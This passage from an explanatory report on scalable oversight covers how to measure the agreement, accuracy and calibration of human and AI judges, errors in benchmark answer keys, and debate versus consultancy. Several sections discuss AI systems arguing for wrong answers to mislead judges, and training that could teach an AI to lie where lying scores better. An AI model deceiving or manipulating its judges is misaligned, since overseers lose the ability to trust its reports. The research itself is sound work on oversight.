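It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so these two reviewers would score about 0.

For *FindTheFlaws*, two doctors read 2,383 sentences from AI-written arguments about surgery and marked the ones they considered faulty. They agreed on 80% of the sentences. If both objected equally often, chance would produce 54% agreement, so kappa would be (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.56. Both doctors faulted only 56% of the sentences that at least one of them faulted.

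Two reviewers can have a high kappa and still often be wrong. Suppose they check 100 programs. Both approve 68, both reject 28, and they split on the other 4, with each approving 2. They agree on 96% of the programs, compared with the 58% expected by chance, so kappa is about 0.90. But 30 of the programs they both approved contain a security fault that neither knows how to spot. If their other shared verdicts are all correct and each is right about 2 of the 4 disputed programs, each reviewer's accuracy is 68%.

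### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key with errors makes a good judge look worse. Take yes-or-no questions on which the judge is right with probability a and the key is wrong with probability e. If their errors are independent, the judge matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

measured agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A judge who is right 90% of the time will match a key that is 10% wrong in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Even a perfect judge would score only 90%. Researchers who know e can work backwards:

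a = (measured agreement − e) / (1 − 2e)

In this example, (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 gives back the 90%.

The result depends heavily on the value used for e. If the researchers assumed that 5% of the key was wrong, they would calculate an accuracy of 86%, and if they assumed 15%, they would calculate 96%. The correction also magnifies sampling error. When 40% of the key is wrong, a sampling error of 2 percentage points becomes 10. When e is 50%, the key contains no information and the formula divides by zero.

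The correction also fails if the judge and the key tend to be wrong about the same questions. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time, and half of their errors coincide. They then differ on only 10% of the questions, so measured agreement is 90% and the formula gives an accuracy of 100%. This could easily happen if the judge and the people who wrote the key learned from the same textbooks or consulted the same AI model.

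The formula also assumes that the key errs equally often in both directions. People checking an AI system's answers may accept wrong ones more often than they reject right ones. Choi and colleagues give a version for estimating the system's accuracy from such checks:

accuracy = (share of answers approved − F) / (S − F)

Researchers can estimate a system's accuracy from fallible human verdicts if they know how often people approve right and wrong answers. Suppose people approve 95% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones, and 75.5% of the system's answers overall. The system's accuracy is then (75.5 − 30) / (95 − 30), or 70%. But researchers have to measure the first two rates on answers they already know to be right or wrong. If those rates are unknown, a single fallible verdict on each answer generally isn't enough to work out the accuracy. Researchers would also need further assumptions, repeated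 verdicts or a trusted way of settling disputes.

### Errors in vetted benchmarks

Faulty answer keys are common even where experts have vetted them. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed the original problems in FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported in June that an update had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

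The answers are usually numbers or formulas, so a correct solver will almost never match a wrong key by luck. If a third of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect solver would score about 67%. The actual drop in score may have been smaller, because correcting a problem doesn't always change its answer.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, checks solutions by running tests. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to choose the 500. OpenAI later had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

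For its audit, OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct programs. But a test that accepts faulty programs makes a problem easier to pass, so the audit would tend to miss such tests. Researchers who recheck an answer key should therefore include a random sample of the cases where the judge and the key agree.

OpenAI also found that the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original human fixes, which suggests the models had seen those fixes in training. It recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, instead. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI has since found serious faults in about 30% of that set's 731 public tasks.

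### Testing a judge's confidence

When a judge states probabilities, researchers can also test whether the judge's confidence matches their accuracy. If the judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better.

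Suppose a judge gives four proposals a 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% chance of being sound, and all except the third are sound. The Brier score is:

(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7² + 0.4²) / 4 = 0.175

Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

A judge can get a good Brier score without being able to tell sound proposals from unsound ones. If 75% of all proposals are sound, a judge who gives every proposal a 75% chance of being sound is perfectly calibrated and scores about 0.19, but their verdicts are useless for training. A judge who says 55% for every sound proposal and 45% for every unsound one separates them perfectly but scores slightly worse, at about 0.20. Researchers should therefore report sensitivity and the false-positive rate alongside the Brier score. Errors in the answer key distort all three measures.

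### Does the scheme reward honesty?

A judge may be accurate only because the AI system happens to be honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary scheme called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In the paper's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would make the judge more than 90% accurate without any oversight.

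They propose measuring how much better the AI system does by arguing for the truth. Their agent score difference is:

log(judge's belief in the right answer when the AI argues for it) − log(judge's belief in the wrong answer when the AI argues for that)

If the judge believes the honest argument with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is 0 and the AI gains nothing by being honest.

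Judge accuracy, by contrast, depends on how often the AI lies. With the same two probabilities, the judge assigns an average probability of 76% to the right answer if the AI is honest nine times out of ten, but 60% if it is honest half the time. The score difference is 0.29 in both cases.

The distinction matters for consultancy, where experimenters have to decide how often the consultant defends the wrong answer. It matters less for a debate between identical debaters who speak at the same time, because the judge sees the same arguments whichever debater we are scoring. The score difference is therefore equivalent to a measure of the judge's accuracy.

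Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the AI agents had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate had the highest score difference. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, and the researchers suspect the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate.

The measure requires known answers and depends on the assumption that a model told to defend a wrong answer behaves like a system that is really trying to deceive. An average can also hide exceptions. If the AI scores better by lying on one type of question, training will teach it to lie there, however well the scheme does elsewhere. Judge accuracy is still worth reporting, because a judge with beliefs of 0.08 and 0.06 also gives a difference of 0.29 but hardly ever believes the AI, even when it is telling the truth.

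### How much information and time is enough?

To estimate how much time judges need, researchers can keep the evidence the same, give judges more and more time, and record their accuracy and how many verdicts change. They can then hold the time fixed and add evidence. Here is an invented result for yes-or-no questions with known answers:

| Time per question | Accuracy | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
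|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 62% | – | – |
| 15 minutes | 74% | 16% | 4% |
| 30 minutes | 81% | 10% | 3% |
| 1 hour | 83% | 4% | 2% |
| 2 hours | 83% | 2% | 2% |

Accuracy stops rising at about an hour, so an hour would be a sensible time limit for similar questions. During the second hour, 4% of verdicts still changed, but as many became wrong as became right.

Researchers need the same judges to answer twice to count changes, but people may be reluctant to abandon a first answer. Researchers can check for this by giving a separate group two hours from the start.

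Small samples can make accuracy seem to level off when it is still rising. With 200 verdicts from a different group of judges at each time limit, chance could easily hide a real gain of 7 percentage points. Testing time and evidence separately can also mislead. An extra hour may not help someone with three excerpts but may greatly help someone with the whole file, so researchers should repeat the time test with more evidence. They should also allow enough time to read the added evidence, or it may do more harm than good.

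Easy questions may also produce an early plateau. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that adding turns to their debates had no significant effect, but they note that their problems were relatively simple and that longer debates might help on harder ones.

Verdicts can also plateau at a wrong answer. Judges stop changing their minds when nothing they read gives them a reason to, and this happens if the decisive document is missing, if every source repeats the same mistake, or if nobody can find the flaw in the argument. In the table, 17% of the verdicts are still wrong after two hours. On questions without known answers, researchers would see only that fewer verdicts were changing, and they could see the same pattern if most of the verdicts were wrong.

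When judges' verdicts stop changing as they learn more, researchers can test whether the judges have seen enough by giving some of them a new piece of evidence, such as a specialist's objection or a document that the others don't have. If many verdicts change, the judges had stopped too early. If few change, the verdicts may be right, or the judges may be ignoring good evidence, and researchers can tell which only by checking the verdicts against a known answer.

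### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

All the strongest tests use questions that somebody can answer. Judges may do worse on questions that nobody can answer reliably than these tests suggest, partly because of how researchers choose the questions. Recchia and colleagues excluded the 97 medical questions on which neither clinician agreed with the answer key, and dropped seven GPQA questions because specialists disagreed with the original authors. This makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but the excluded questions are probably the most similar to the ones that need oversight.

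AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for tests on tasks that have no single verifiable solution, such as giving research advice. One suggestion is to hide some of an AI agent's actions from the judge to simulate human limits. Researchers would still know what the agent had done, so they could score the judge's verdicts. As in the hidden-text debates, though, this doesn't represent a judge who sees everything but can't understand it.

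AISI also wants evidence that a test of research advice measures something separate from the general progress that comes from more computing power and training on checkable tasks. Otherwise, a model might improve its score by getting better at mathematics and programming, and researchers would learn little about its advice.

Researchers can partly test Cotra's hope that methods which work across several fields will also work slightly beyond the experts' level. They could measure judges' accuracy on easier questions, use it to predict their accuracy on harder questions with known answers, and then check the prediction. A sudden drop in accuracy would be a reason not to extrapolate further.

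### Expert rankings of open-ended work

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (August 2026) asked experts to judge work that has no full answer key. AI agents received research papers with one figure removed and had an hour to reproduce the figure by running their own experiments. Many of the original experiments were too large for this, so the agents had to decide how to scale them down.

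The 20 experts had or were studying for doctorates, and received £150 per task plus bonuses. For each task, they got:

- the paper, with the original figure and its caption
- the instructions that the agents had followed
- each agent's figure and written report
- its code and a full record of its work

The evaluators first explained what the original figure showed and how they would reproduce it. Then they ranked three or six attempts without knowing which model had made them, and gave a specific reason for each placement. According to their guide, which set no time limit, there was "no answer key beyond the gold figure and the paper".

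Falck and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On ten tasks with six attempts each, tau between two experts was 0.30, so they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The researchers chose these tasks because two versions of an AI judge disagreed about them, so the attempts were probably harder to rank than usual. In another part of the study, they chose attempts on which the AI judge strongly preferred the researchers' own agent, Faraday, to both competitors. Experts also put Faraday first in 71% of those rankings, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

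Low agreement could mean that some experts were wrong or that they reasonably valued different things. Researchers could partly find out which by planting an attempt with a serious fault, such as data the agent had invented, and checking whether experts rank that attempt last.

### From AI judges to human judges

Falck and colleagues used the AI judge to train Faraday, so its agreement with people matters. The judge had 10 minutes per attempt, could run the agent's code, and followed criteria that another model had written for the task. On the ten disputed tasks, tau was 0.66 between two runs of the judge but only 0.19 between the judge and the experts. The judge was much more consistent than the experts, yet it agreed with them less than they agreed with each other. During training, the researchers averaged three of the judge's scores for each attempt, which reduces only random variation.

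The gap also matters for research on debate, much of which uses AI models in place of people. Results from an AI judge don't automatically apply to human judges, since Carro and colleagues found that the same debates helped people judge but made some models judge worse. To justify the substitution, researchers need to have people and the AI judge decide the same random sample of cases, and compare how often each accepts right and wrong answers.

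This comparison can take more human effort than the AI judge saves. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human checks are needed to measure an AI judge's error rates well enough to estimate another model's accuracy from the judge's verdicts. They compared this with the number needed if people checked the model's answers themselves. Using an AI judge reduced the number of human checks in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and model on the text questions, and in none on the questions with images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, this method needed about four times as many human checks as direct checking.

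The calculation assumes that the human checks are correct. If they aren't, the comparison shows only how often the AI judge agrees with people. Researchers can correct for known human error rates if people and the AI judge make mistakes independently, but a convincing wrong answer may well fool both.
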